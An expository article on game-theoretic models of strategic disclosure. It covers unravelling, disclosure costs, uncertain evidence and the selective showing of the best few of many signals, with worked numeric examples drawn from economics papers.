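# Strategic disclosure of covariates to an evaluator who reads the selection

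## The agent, the evaluator and the evidence

Strategic disclosure occurs when someone chooses which evidence to show a person who will judge them by it. In the standard model, an agent knows many facts about himself and can prove any of them, but can show only a few. An evaluator sees what he shows and estimates something about him that she cannot observe, such as how productive he would be in a job. Economists have studied games of this kind since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper on them. In their survey of the field, *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) name these two papers as the seminal work.

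A job applicant has an arrest on his record. The employer knows about the arrest, his degrees and his past jobs, but not that he is an environmental activist, which might change how she sees the arrest. In the interview, he has time to mention his activism and perhaps one or two other facts. If the employer simply adds what she hears to what she already knows, a well-chosen fact should help him. But she may also wonder why he mentioned his activism rather than, say, his sleeping habits or his taste in books, and what she concludes may reduce that benefit.

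The example comes from *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), which compares human evaluators, who can hear about a person's unusual circumstances, with algorithms that take the same fixed inputs from everyone. Its model applies to any evaluator who sees only part of the facts.

### Covariates, types and capacity

The model describes each agent by a list of n covariates, x₁ to xₙ, each a recorded characteristic with the value 0 or 1. The evaluator always sees the standard covariates, such as a job applicant's work history, education and grades. She sees the nonstandard ones only if the agent reveals them or she asks. Iakovlev and Liang give social media activity, sleep data from a wearable device and hobbies as examples. Every possible list is equally common in the population.

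The evaluator wants to estimate the agent's type, y. The type is a function of the agent's full list of covariates, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), so an evaluator who knew f and saw the whole list would know y exactly. The function can take any form, and its form greatly affects how far disclosure can move her estimate. For example, suppose x₁ is standard, 99 other covariates are nonstandard, and the type is c when x₁ and x₂ match and −c when they differ. An evaluator who sees only x₁ estimates 0, but an agent whose two values match can show x₂ and move her estimate to c. If the type were equal to x₁ instead, nothing he added would change her estimate.

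The agent's facts are verifiable evidence, meaning he can withhold them but cannot falsify them. What a piece of evidence proves depends on who else could have produced it. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, someone who can play the piano may perform a sonata or bang on the keys, while someone who can't play can only bang. A sonata therefore proves that a person can play, but there is no way to prove that one can't. In the Iakovlev–Liang model, by contrast, an agent can prove that a covariate is 0 as easily as that it is 1.

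Capacity is the largest number of nonstandard covariates that the agent can show. Iakovlev and Liang set it as a share α_h of n, rounded down, so a share of 10% with 100 covariates allows ten. This limit can prevent an agent from proving together what he could prove separately. For example, a pianist who plays both classical music and blues, but has time for only one piece, can prove either skill but not both. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that each agent has a single disclosure that proves everything he could prove piece by piece, a property that Ben-Porath and colleagues call normality. An agent who can't show his whole list has no such disclosure, so he has to choose which covariates to show.

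Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion resemble disclosure but give different results. In cheap talk, the agent can make any claim, true or false, without penalty. An applicant who wants a high evaluation whatever his type would then always make the most flattering claim, and the employer would learn nothing from it. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to an information policy before he learns the facts, as a school might fix its grading rules before the exam. He never has to resist the temptation to reveal a good fact afterwards, which is why no equilibrium of the disclosure game in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) leaves him better off than commitment would.

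### What the evaluator reports

The evaluator's loss is the square of her error, (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is her evaluation. Write m for the mean of y given everything she knows and believes. Her expected loss then splits into two parts:

E[(ŷ − y)²] = Var(y) + (ŷ − m)².

She cannot change the variance, and the other part is smallest, at zero, when ŷ = m, so she reports the conditional mean. If she thinks the type is 10 or 6 with equal chances, her average squared error is 4 if she reports 8, 5 if she reports 7 and 8 if she reports 10. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the assumption also covers an employer who sets a wage equal to expected productivity and a stock market that prices a firm at its expected value.

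In most of these models, the agent only wants ŷ to be high. Some agents, such as a patient awaiting a diagnosis, want it to be accurate instead. Iakovlev and Liang allow for both.

### Two readings of one fact

The evaluator's estimate depends on what "given everything she knows" includes. On a face-value reading, she updates on the disclosed facts as if someone had picked them without regard to their content. She averages the types of all the covariate lists that match what she has seen. On a strategic reading, she also asks which agents would have chosen to show exactly these facts.

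An example adapted from Iakovlev and Liang, with invented numbers, illustrates the difference. The two covariates, both nonstandard, are whether the applicant reads a lot (x₁) and whether he climbs (x₂). Reading adds 6 to his productivity and climbing adds 4. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the employer's estimate of his productivity before the interview is 5. Each applicant can mention at most one covariate.

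If the employer takes proof at face value, an applicant who proves that he reads could be type 10 or type 6, so she reports 8. One who proves that he climbs could be type 10 or type 4, so she reports 7. An applicant would get 2 for proving that he does not read, 3 for proving that he does not climb, and 5 for staying silent. Each applicant chooses the option available to him that gives the highest estimate.

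| Applicant | x₁ | x₂ | Type | Shows | Face-value evaluation | Strategic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and climbs | 1 | 1 | 10 | reading | 8 | 8 |
| Reads only | 1 | 0 | 6 | reading | 8 | 8 |
| Climbs only | 0 | 1 | 4 | climbing | 7 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | | 5 | | 7 | 5 |

The last column keeps the applicants' choices the same and changes only how the employer interprets them. Both applicants who read mention it, so 8 is still the right estimate for reading. But an applicant mentions climbing only when he has no reading to mention. An employer who realises this lowers her estimate for climbing from 7 to 4, though the disclosed fact is the same. Her estimate for silence falls from 5 to 0 because only the applicant with neither trait stays silent. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, treats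 this kind of scepticism as a key feature of communication with evidence: the receiver assumes that any incomplete disclosure hides something unfavourable. In the classic models, this scepticism contributes to a chain of inferences, called unravelling, that ends with nothing hidden.

Reading the evidence at face value is correct when the evaluator picks the questions without knowing the answers, or when a rule forces disclosure. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe Shin's (2003) stock market model, in which a manager sometimes learns whether a project has succeeded. If he must publish whatever he learns, silence means that he learned nothing, and the share price doesn't change. If he can choose whether to publish, silence is bad news and the price falls.

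Strategic reading also requires that the agent know which facts help him. Iakovlev and Liang therefore make f common knowledge in their disclosure game, and they note that an agent with no idea of f would reveal nothing by his choice of covariates. Human readers seem to fall between the two readings. In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin and by Farina and colleagues, which Iakovlev and Liang cite, subjects made some allowance for selection but not enough.

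### Equilibrium, and disclosures that nobody expected

The strategic column rests on a guess about what applicants do, and applicants who foresee the new evaluations might do something else. Here they don't. Someone who reads and climbs still prefers 8 to the 4 that climbing would now bring, and the applicant who only climbs prefers 4 to the 0 for silence. Choices and evaluations fit each other, which is the idea behind perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Shishkin and colleagues set out four conditions for it. In the language of the interview:

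- each agent shows whatever earns him the most, among the things that he can truthfully show;
- the evaluator's response is the best one given her beliefs;
- her beliefs follow from the agents' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies;
- after any disclosure at all, expected or not, she rules out every agent who could not have made it.

Bayes' rule does not determine the employer's belief after a disclosure that no agent makes in equilibrium, because applying it would require dividing by zero. Nobody in the table proves that he does not read. If somebody did, the employer would know that his type was 4 or 0, and the definition would let her hold any belief about which. Her belief still matters, because if she averaged the two and reported 2, the applicant with neither trait would make this disclosure instead of staying silent. The equilibrium holds only if she believes the disclosure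 comes from him and reports 0.

Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, restrict such beliefs slightly further by requiring that some strategy of the agents, even if not the one they follow, could produce them. This rules out no additional beliefs in the interview, where every applicant always has something else he could have shown.

The fourth condition, however, can rule out the equilibrium that Iakovlev and Liang propose to show that one without randomised strategies always exists. In their proposal, every agent stays silent and the evaluator gives any unexpected disclosure the same evaluation as silence. In the interview that evaluation is 5. But proof of reading leaves only the types 10 and 6, and no belief about those two has a mean of 5. Either type could disclose the proof and get at least 6. Universal silence is therefore not an equilibrium of this game, though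 the game has others, and the general existence claim needs a different argument.

One of those others changes who gains. Suppose both climbers mention climbing. A mention of climbing is then worth 7, the average of 10 and 4. Only the applicant who reads and does not climb now mentions reading, so a mention of reading is worth 6. The applicant who does both has no reason to switch, since 7 is more than 6. The applicant with neither trait still gets 0, again assuming the evaluator holds sceptical beliefs after anything unexpected. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into either pattern, and a strategic reader must know which one she is in to say what a mention of climbing is worth.

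### Three senses of gain

Whether a gain available under face-value reading survives strategic reading depends on which of three things "gain" means, and the interview already gives more than one answer. All three are measured from what the agent would get if he showed no nonstandard covariates and the evaluator drew no inference from that, which here is 5.

| Gain over 5 | Face value | Strategic, readers mention reading | Strategic, climbers mention climbing |
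|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (climbs only) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Best-placed agent | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average across agents | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For a single agent, Iakovlev and Liang call the face-value gain the value of context. It is the highest payoff he can reach by showing no more facts than his capacity allows, minus his payoff from showing nothing. They then average this gain over all the type functions f that the agent considers possible. The best facts are chosen separately for each f before the averaging, as though by somebody who knew f, so the average is a generous upper limit on the expected gain of an agent who does not know f.

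The gain of the best-placed agent is the largest value of context for anyone in the population. It matters when a single badly misjudged person can cause trouble, and Iakovlev and Liang mention a hospital that a patient might sue over an algorithm's error. They prove that this gain and the single agent's gain both shrink towards zero, in expectation, as the number of covariates grows, provided that the agent starts with no idea what the nonstandard ones mean.

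The average across agents is taken over people, with f held fixed. If agents care only about the height of the evaluation and value each extra point equally, this average is the same in every equilibrium under strategic reading. The evaluator's reports are conditional means, which average to the overall mean when weighted by how often each occurs, so gains to some applicants are offset by losses to others. Under face-value reading, the average evaluation can differ from the overall mean because the evaluator is wrong about how the facts reached her. The employer in the table gives an average evaluation of 7 to people who are worth an average of 5.

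Agents who want accuracy, by contrast, can all gain together. With no disclosure, the employer's average squared error is 13. When applicants show their most flattering fact and she takes it at face value, the error falls only to 10.5. If she takes into account that they chose which fact to show, the same disclosures reduce the error to 2.

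## The classic unravelling argument and the meaning of silence

In the interview, an employer who asked herself why an applicant had said nothing concluded that he had nothing good to say. In the classic theory of disclosure, this reasoning lets the evaluator learn every agent's type, including the types of those who would rather hide it, if each agent can prove exactly what his type is and a few other conditions hold. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both make the argument for a seller who knows the quality of his goods. Grossman's version generalises an earlier result from *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980).

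### From 3 down to 1

Suppose an agent's type is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. He holds a certificate that proves his type, he can show it for free, and he wants the highest evaluation he can get. The evaluator knows all of this. Four steps lead to her reading of silence:

1. If nobody showed a certificate, a silent agent could be any of the five types, so she would give him 3. Types 4 and 5 can do better by showing their certificates.
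2. Silence now comes only from types 1, 2 and 3, so it earns 2. Type 3 does better by showing his certificate.
3. That leaves types 1 and 2, and silence earns 1.5. Type 2 shows his certificate.
4. Only type 1 is left, and silence earns 1.

Type 1 gets 1 whether he shows his certificate or not. He may well stay silent, but she knows what he is.

At each step, the best of the silent types gets less by staying silent than he would by proving his type. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) attributes the unravelling result to this incentive. In the classic games, every pool of types contains someone who strictly prefers to leave it.

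The steps are only a way of finding the answer, and with a continuous range of types they never end. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith imagines students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 wants to reveal too. The rest then average 2.45, and with each further step the average of the silent students gets closer to 2.0 without reaching it.

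Milgrom's proof compares averages instead of using a chain of steps. An agent can always prove his type y, so his evaluation ŷ is never below y in equilibrium. The evaluator reports conditional means, so the average of ŷ across agents equals the average of y. If any agent's evaluation were above his type, the average of ŷ would be above the average of y, so ŷ = y for everyone.

In both papers, the agent may also make vague statements, provided they are true. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples, and he says it holds at least six. The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she should assume the box is empty. Vagueness therefore gains him nothing. The buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what she has heard, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

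Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose what they know as well as forbid them to lie. Under his assumptions it need not, because a seller who can't lie will reveal everything anyway, even a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

### What the argument needs

The result depends on five premises:

- The agent can prove his exact type.
- Disclosure is free.
- The evaluator knows that he has the evidence.
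- She knows that he wants a higher evaluation.
- She is sceptical, so she treats silence as a choice and asks who would have made it.

The first is slightly stronger than necessary. Labels of the form "at least six" would be enough for Grossman's apple seller, because a sceptical buyer would read "at least six" as "exactly six". But each type must have some proof that no lower type could give.

Scepticism follows partly from equilibrium. If only type 1 stays silent, the evaluator can infer this from Bayes' rule. If all five types show their certificates, though, silence never happens and Bayes' rule doesn't apply. Full disclosure then holds only if she would take a silent agent for type 1. Milgrom also has to exclude an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report. The seller would then have no reason to make an informative one, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Milgrom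 excludes this by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, expected or not.

An evaluator who isn't sceptical would keep evaluating silent agents at 3. Types 1 and 2 would then stay silent, types 4 and 5 would show their certificates, and type 3 would be indifferent. The average evaluation would be 3.6, although the average type is 3, because she would overestimate types 1 and 2.

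The fourth premise fails if some agents want to look bad. A firm might want investors to think that demand for its product is strong, but as Smith notes, the same news can attract new competitors. Suppose that half the agents of each type want a high evaluation and half want a low one, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. If she rates silent agents 3, types 4 and 5 who want to look good show their certificates, and so do types 1 and 2 who want to look bad. The silent agents are then low types who want to look good, high types who want to look bad, and any type 3s who don't disclose. Their average type is 3, which matches their rating, so this is an equilibrium in which the evaluator thinks no worse of a silent agent than she did at the start.

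Unravelling can also fail because an agent gains nothing by revealing his type exactly. Ali and colleagues study a buyer who can prove how much he values a good before a monopolist sets her price. If he proves that it is worth 0.8 to him, she charges 0.8 and he gains nothing. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no buyer discloses anything, she charges 0.5. But buyers can do better with vague proof. Those with values above 0.5 prove only that, and still pay 0.5. Those with values between 0.25 and 0.5 prove only that, and pay 0.25, and so on down. Every buyer now gets the good, and the average buyer's gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, supported by the seller's belief that a silent buyer has the highest value. Ali and colleagues show that, in a broad class of such games, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any payoffs that committing to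 an information policy could produce.

### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. The cost might be an auditor's fee or the harm done when competitors read the disclosure. Smith mentions firms that black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, which suggests that they have the information and find it costly to share.

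Let types be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let proof cost c. An agent of type y who discloses ends up with y − c. Disclosure is worth more to higher types, so in equilibrium there is a threshold T: agents above T disclose and those below it stay silent. The silent types run from 0 to T, so the evaluator gives them T/2. An agent exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices:

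T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1, the earlier chain of reasoning still starts, but it stops before it reaches the lowest values. When silence earns 0.5, agents above 0.6 gain by disclosing. Silence then earns 0.3, so agents above 0.4 disclose. The threshold falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and converges to 0.2, so agents above 0.2 disclose and silence earns 0.1. If the cost c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

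In this case, the worst agents benefit because slightly better ones stay silent to save the fee. An agent of type 0.18 gets only 0.1 by staying silent, but proving his type would leave him with 0.08 after the fee. He therefore stays silent, which raises the evaluation of the silent agents below him.

The fee is also a waste for the agents as a group. The average evaluation is 0.5 whatever they do, because the evaluator's estimates are right on average. With c = 0.1, four agents in five pay the fee, so the average agent ends up with 0.42, compared with 0.5 if nobody could disclose. Jovanovic concludes that markets produce too much disclosure, and that a government should subsidise sales without disclosure instead of making disclosure mandatory. He warns that the result seems to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent their goods.

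A given disclosure cost keeps a smaller share of agents silent when types vary more. If types ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold would still be 2c, but half as large a share of agents would fall below it. Better information has a similar effect. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's 1990 finding that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does a firm more harm.

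### When the agent may have no evidence

In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom saw that this assumption was extreme, and suggested making the number of facts the seller holds random and impossible to verify. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed a simple model of this kind, in which an agent has evidence of his type with probability p, whatever his type is. Otherwise he has no evidence, and he can't prove that he has none.

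Types are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosure is free. Agents with evidence disclose if their type is above a threshold T. Two groups are silent. A share 1 − p of all agents have no evidence, and their average type is ½. A share pT have evidence but keep it back, and their average type is T/2. The evaluator's estimate for silence is the weighted average of the two:

s = [(1 − p) · ½ + pT · T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

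Because proof is free, the agent at the threshold is indifferent when s = T. Putting T in place of s and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0,

and its positive solution is

T = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

When p = ½, the equation is T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. As p rises to 1, T falls to 0 and unravelling returns, but slowly. The threshold is still 0.24 when 90% of agents have evidence, and 0.09 when 99% do.

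Here, agents with bad evidence stay silent, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from agents who have none. With p = ½, out of every 100 agents, 50 have no evidence and about 21 are hiding it. The 50 would get 0.5 on average if the evaluator could identify them, but they get 0.414. The 21 have an average value of 0.207 but also get 0.414. The first group's total loss equals the second group's total gain.

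| | Proof costs 0.1 | Half of agents have evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | types above 0.2 | types above 0.414 who have evidence |
| Evaluation of silence | 0.1 | 0.414 |
| Share of agents who stay silent | 20% | 71% |
| Who gets more than his type by silence | types below 0.1 | types below 0.414, with or without evidence |
| Who gets less than his type by silence | types from 0.1 to 0.2 | types above 0.414 without evidence |

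The evaluator is as sceptical as she can consistently be. Silence would earn 0.5 if agents with evidence never hid it, and also if they always hid it. Between these extremes it would earn less, with the minimum at the equilibrium threshold. Smith credits this property to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011). It makes sense because agents leave the silent group when they are better than its average and join it when they are worse, and both moves lower the average.

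There is also only one equilibrium threshold. If there were two, silent agents would get a higher evaluation in one equilibrium than in the other. Agents who stay silent in the better equilibrium would gain and the rest would lose nothing, so the average evaluation would be higher. But the average evaluation must be ½ in both. This argument doesn't work when disclosure has a cost, because the amount agents waste on fees can then differ between equilibria.

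The spread of types also affects the two models differently. In the uncertain-evidence model, doubling the range from 0–1 to 0–2 doubles the threshold, so the same share of agents disclose. Smith proves that this share also stays the same when types are normally distributed. If the spread grew and the threshold stayed fixed below the mean, fewer types would lie above it. But the types below it would also be worse on average, which lowers the evaluation of silence and therefore the threshold. The two effects on the share cancel exactly.

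Smith suggests that the model fits drug companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times that investors can't predict. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example where the amount of evidence is uncertain. New hedge funds often trade with their own money before they take outside investors. Investors don't know when this period began, so a manager can leave out the early returns. However long a record he shows, investors can't rule out a longer one, so they remain somewhat suspicious.

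### A single model with random costs

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both problems as one. Each agent has a type y and a disclosure cost c, and he knows both. The evaluator knows only how the costs are distributed. If silence earns s, he discloses when y − c is at least s. So in any equilibrium where some agents are silent, s must satisfy

s = E[y | y − c < s].

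If everyone has the same cost c, this is the Jovanovic–Verrecchia model. Let s be the payoff from silence. For types between 0 and 1, agents below s + c stay silent, so s = (s + c)/2, which gives s = c and a threshold of 2c, as before. If the cost is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise, this is the Dye model, because an agent with an infinite cost behaves like one with no evidence. Other cost distributions give cases in between. For example, if half the agents have no evidence and the other half must pay 0.1 to show it, the threshold is about 0.518 and silent agents receive about 0.418.

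Unravelling requires that no agent's disclosure cost exceed the amount by which his type exceeds the worst type. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that, when the lowest possible type is 0, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if y − c is at least 0 with probability one, where y is the agent's type and c is his cost. An agent whose cost is higher than this would rather stay silent, even if the evaluator then took him for the worst type. The condition fails under a fixed cost for types between 0 and c, and in the Dye model for everyone without evidence.

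Everyone may still disclose when the cost of disclosure grows with the agent's type. Suppose that types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that proof costs 30% of an agent's type, so an agent of type y keeps 0.7y. If silence earned s, the agents with y below s/0.7 would stay silent, and their average type would be at most s/1.4. This is less than s, so no positive value of s works, and everyone discloses despite the cost. Disclosure costs therefore don't always produce silence, although textbook accounts often suggest that they do.

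The condition guarantees that full disclosure is possible, but other equilibria may exist. Suppose proof costs 60% of an agent's type instead. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium if silence earns 0. But if silence earns 0.5, even the best agent prefers it to the 0.4 that proof would leave him, so everyone is silent and 0.5 is the correct estimate. Bertomeu and colleagues choose between such equilibria with a test called neologism-proofness. Starting from full disclosure, an agent could tell the evaluator, "Treat me as average, because everyone would rather be treated as average than pay for proof." All the agents would gain by saying this if she believed it, so she has good reason to believe it. The test always selects the equilibrium in which silence earns the most, so it rejects full disclosure whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists.

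The choice of equilibrium affects the model's predictions. In one of their examples, the population mixes a group with types around 2.7 and a larger group with types around 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. The equilibrium payoff from silence can be about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost leads to more disclosure, which would make the model hard to use. The test selects the equilibrium at 5.8, where a higher cost leads to less disclosure.

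They also show that full disclosure becomes possible in every version of the model if agents can waste money in public. If proof has a fixed cost of 0.1, an agent of type 0.06 can't afford it, but he can spend 0.06 on a useless document, and the evaluator can infer his type from the amount. This equilibrium is fragile because he ends up with nothing and would do equally well by spending any other amount below 0.1, so he has no reason to choose the amount that reveals his type.

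Part of the case for random costs is empirical: with a fixed cost or uncertain evidence, no agent ever discloses news below a threshold, but real firms often publish forecasts of poor earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues fit their model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms, measuring news by how far earnings differed from analysts' expectations. They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.77 standard deviations of earnings, with a standard deviation of 4.04.

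These numbers suggest that the estimated "cost" includes many other motives. Under the fitted distribution, about a third of costs are negative, so those firms would gain from disclosure itself. The news has only a small effect on disclosure. The estimated chance of a forecast rises from 34% when earnings match expectations to 38% when they are one standard deviation better. The estimates also assume that costs are unrelated to the news. Without that assumption, the data can't determine the size of the costs.

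### When the agent can't prove everything

The unravelling argument assumes that the agent can prove his exact type. An agent with limited capacity can't prove his whole list of covariates, even if he has evidence for every one, the evaluator knows that he has it, and showing a few of them is free.

Milgrom's proof relied on nobody getting less than his type, because anyone could prove his type. In the interview, the applicant who reads and climbs can mention only one of these facts, so he gets less than his type in both equilibria. That allows someone else to get more than his type. For example, the applicant who only reads does so when both readers mention reading. If the applicants had time for two facts each, unravelling would return, and they would get 10, 6, 4 and 0.

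Capacity also changes what the evaluator can infer from a missing fact. An agent with 100 nonstandard covariates and room for ten must leave out 90, however good they are. He can therefore conceal bad facts among the good ones that didn't fit. The evaluator has to ask why he preferred the ten he showed, rather than treat each omission as she would a missing certificate.

The limit does no harm if a few covariates are enough to prove the type. In the earlier example, where the type depends only on whether x₁ and x₂ match, an evaluator who doesn't see x₂ concludes that the two differ, and the other 98 covariates don't matter. But when the type depends on more covariates than the agent can show, even his best disclosure leaves him pooled with agents of other types.

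Agents in the random-cost model reveal either everything or nothing, so the model doesn't cover this problem. But Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the k most favourable.

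## Showing the best few of many signals

Milgrom's buyer, who can take in only K of N observations, is a simple case of an evaluator who sees selected facts. The agent has N signals about his type and can prove any of them, but can show at most K. Both sides know N, K and what every signal means, so the evaluator can tell whether a fact is good or bad news, which she might not be able to do with an unfamiliar covariate. For an agent of a given type, the signals are independent draws from one distribution. The better the type, the more likely high signals are relative to low ones.

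To see why Milgrom's agent shows his K highest signals, suppose he has test scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2 and can show two. If he shows the 9 and the 7, the evaluator concludes that each hidden score is at most 7. If he showed the 9 and the 4, she would conclude that each hidden score was at most 4. Replacing the 4 with the 7 therefore raises both a score she sees and the upper limit she infers for the scores she doesn't see. Showing only the 9 would be even worse for him, because she would assume that every hidden score was as bad as possible.

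The game has other equilibria, including some in which the agent shows fewer than K signals. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory experiment on this model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They focus on the equilibrium in which the agent shows the K highest signals, and they show that it is the only one in which more favourable evidence always earns a more favourable response. Their agent also knows his type but can't prove it.

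### How a good signal loses its value

Suppose half of all agents are good (type 1) and half are bad (type 0), so an evaluation is the probability that the agent is good. Each signal is favourable with probability 0.8 for a good agent and 0.4 for a bad one, and otherwise unfavourable. Each agent can show one signal, so he shows a favourable one if he has any.

A good agent has at least one favourable signal with probability 1 − 0.2ᴺ, and a bad agent with probability 1 − 0.6ᴺ. By Bayes' rule, the evaluation after a favourable signal is

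(1 − 0.2ᴺ) / [(1 − 0.2ᴺ) + (1 − 0.6ᴺ)],

and the evaluation after silence is

0.2ᴺ / (0.2ᴺ + 0.6ᴺ) = 1 / (1 + 3ᴺ).

Showing an unfavourable signal earns the same as silence, because the evaluator concludes either way that he had nothing better.

| Signals the agent has (N) | Bad agents with a favourable signal | Evaluation after a favourable signal | Evaluation after silence | Agents with nothing favourable |
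|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.667 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 0.559 | 0.036 | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.502 | 0.00002 | 0.3% |

The signal is the same in every row. But with ten signals to choose from, nearly every bad agent can find a favourable one, so showing one is almost no evidence that the agent is good. Showing nothing becomes much stronger evidence that the agent is bad, because a good agent almost never draws ten unfavourable signals.

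An evaluator who took the signal at face value would report 0.667 in every row, which is 0.167 above the 0.5 she would report with no evidence. An evaluator who reads the signal strategically raises her report by 0.059 when N is 3 and by 0.002 when N is 10. As N goes from 1 to 10, the average evaluation of good agents drops from 0.583 to 0.502, while that of bad agents rises from 0.417 to 0.498.

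### Concealment and selection

Farina and colleagues distinguish concealment, which is showing fewer signals than the limit allows, from selection, which is choosing which signals to show. If the limit K equals the number of signals N, an agent can only conceal. If N is much larger than K, he usually has enough good signals to reach the limit, so he has no reason to conceal. In the example, the share of agents with a reason to stay silent falls from 40% to 0.3%.

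A rule that everyone must show exactly K signals ends concealment but not selection. With N = 10 and K = 1, nearly every agent would comply by showing the favourable signal he would have shown anyway.

Farina and colleagues consider other rules an employer could set. She could ask for two letters of recommendation instead of one, which raises K. In the equilibrium where agents show their best signals, this always gives her more information, at least if she has time to read both. She could also name the particular facts she wants, which reduces the agent's choice and so works like a smaller N. That can help or hurt her, because disclosure is sometimes more informative when the agent has more to choose from.

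### When more choice tells the evaluator more

One measure of how much the evaluator learns is r, the correlation between the agent's type and her evaluation. Her average squared error is Var(y)(1 − r²), so a higher correlation means a smaller error. In the example, r falls with every increase in N. But if favourable signals are rarer, with probability 0.6 for good agents and 0.2 for bad ones, r rises at first as N increases.

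| N | r when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 | r when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.238 |

With one signal, 40% of good agents in the rarer case have nothing favourable to show. With three signals, only 6% of them have nothing favourable, compared with about half of the bad agents. Silence is then a fairly reliable sign of a bad agent, and still common enough to be useful. Farina and colleagues call this benefit the revelation effect. Beyond three signals, it is outweighed by the growing number of bad agents who have something favourable to show, which they call the imitation effect.

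Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied this case with one disclosure and signals that take two values. They showed that informativeness can rise and fall as the number of available signals, N, grows, and gave conditions under which it eventually goes to zero. They concluded that limiting an informed party's discretion can make his disclosures more informative and so improve decisions. Farina and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of disclosures, K, and to signals that take more than two values. In their laboratory design, where signals take four values, the predicted correlation with K = 3 rises from 0.70 at N = 3 to 0.85 at N = 10, then falls to 0.24 at N = 50.

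The eventual fall to zero depends on there being a best possible signal, which everyone has once N is large enough. If signals have no upper limit, better agents can keep finding higher ones, and selection may even help the evaluator. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies when she learns more from the highest results in a larger sample than from the same number of random results.

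A drug's true effect is either 0 (useless) or 1 (effective). Each trial result is the effect plus random noise, and the regulator sees one result. She approves the drug if the result is above a cutoff, set so that she approves 20% of useless drugs. If she knows that the company is showing her the best of ten results, she raises the cutoff to keep that share at 20%. The table gives the share of effective drugs that she then rejects, for the standard form of each noise distribution.

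| Noise | One random result | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44% | 18% |
| Gumbel | 55% | 55% |
| Exponential | 46% | 54% |

With normal noise, very high values are so rare that the best of ten draws is fairly predictable. Its variance is about 0.34, compared with 1 for a single draw, so the regulator can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more precise reading than a random result would give her. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, and the best of ten draws has a variance of 1.55, compared with 1 for a single draw. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes, choosing the best of k draws shifts the distribution of the result up by log k without changing its shape. After the regulator subtracts log k, the result is exactly as informative as a random one.

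A 2018 version of the paper by Di Tillio and colleagues gives the general condition for a single disclosed result. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the noise. Having more results to choose from always makes the disclosed one more informative if and only if −log F is log-concave, meaning that log(−log F) is concave. Roughly, the upper tail must be no thicker than the Gumbel's and the lower tail no thinner. When the company shows several results, it is enough that the ratio of the noise density to F is log-concave, which is a slightly stronger condition. The normal and logistic distributions satisfy both conditions.

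Selection can therefore benefit the company even when the regulator fully allows for it. Di Tillio and colleagues find that if more choice makes the evidence more accurate, the company gains when the regulator would otherwise reject the drug, and loses when she would otherwise approve it. This is consistent with the earlier result that strategic reading leaves the average evaluation unchanged, because the company cares about whether the evaluation passes a threshold, and better evidence can make it pass more often. With Gumbel noise, the extra trials don't change anyone's decision, so the company loses exactly what it paid for them.

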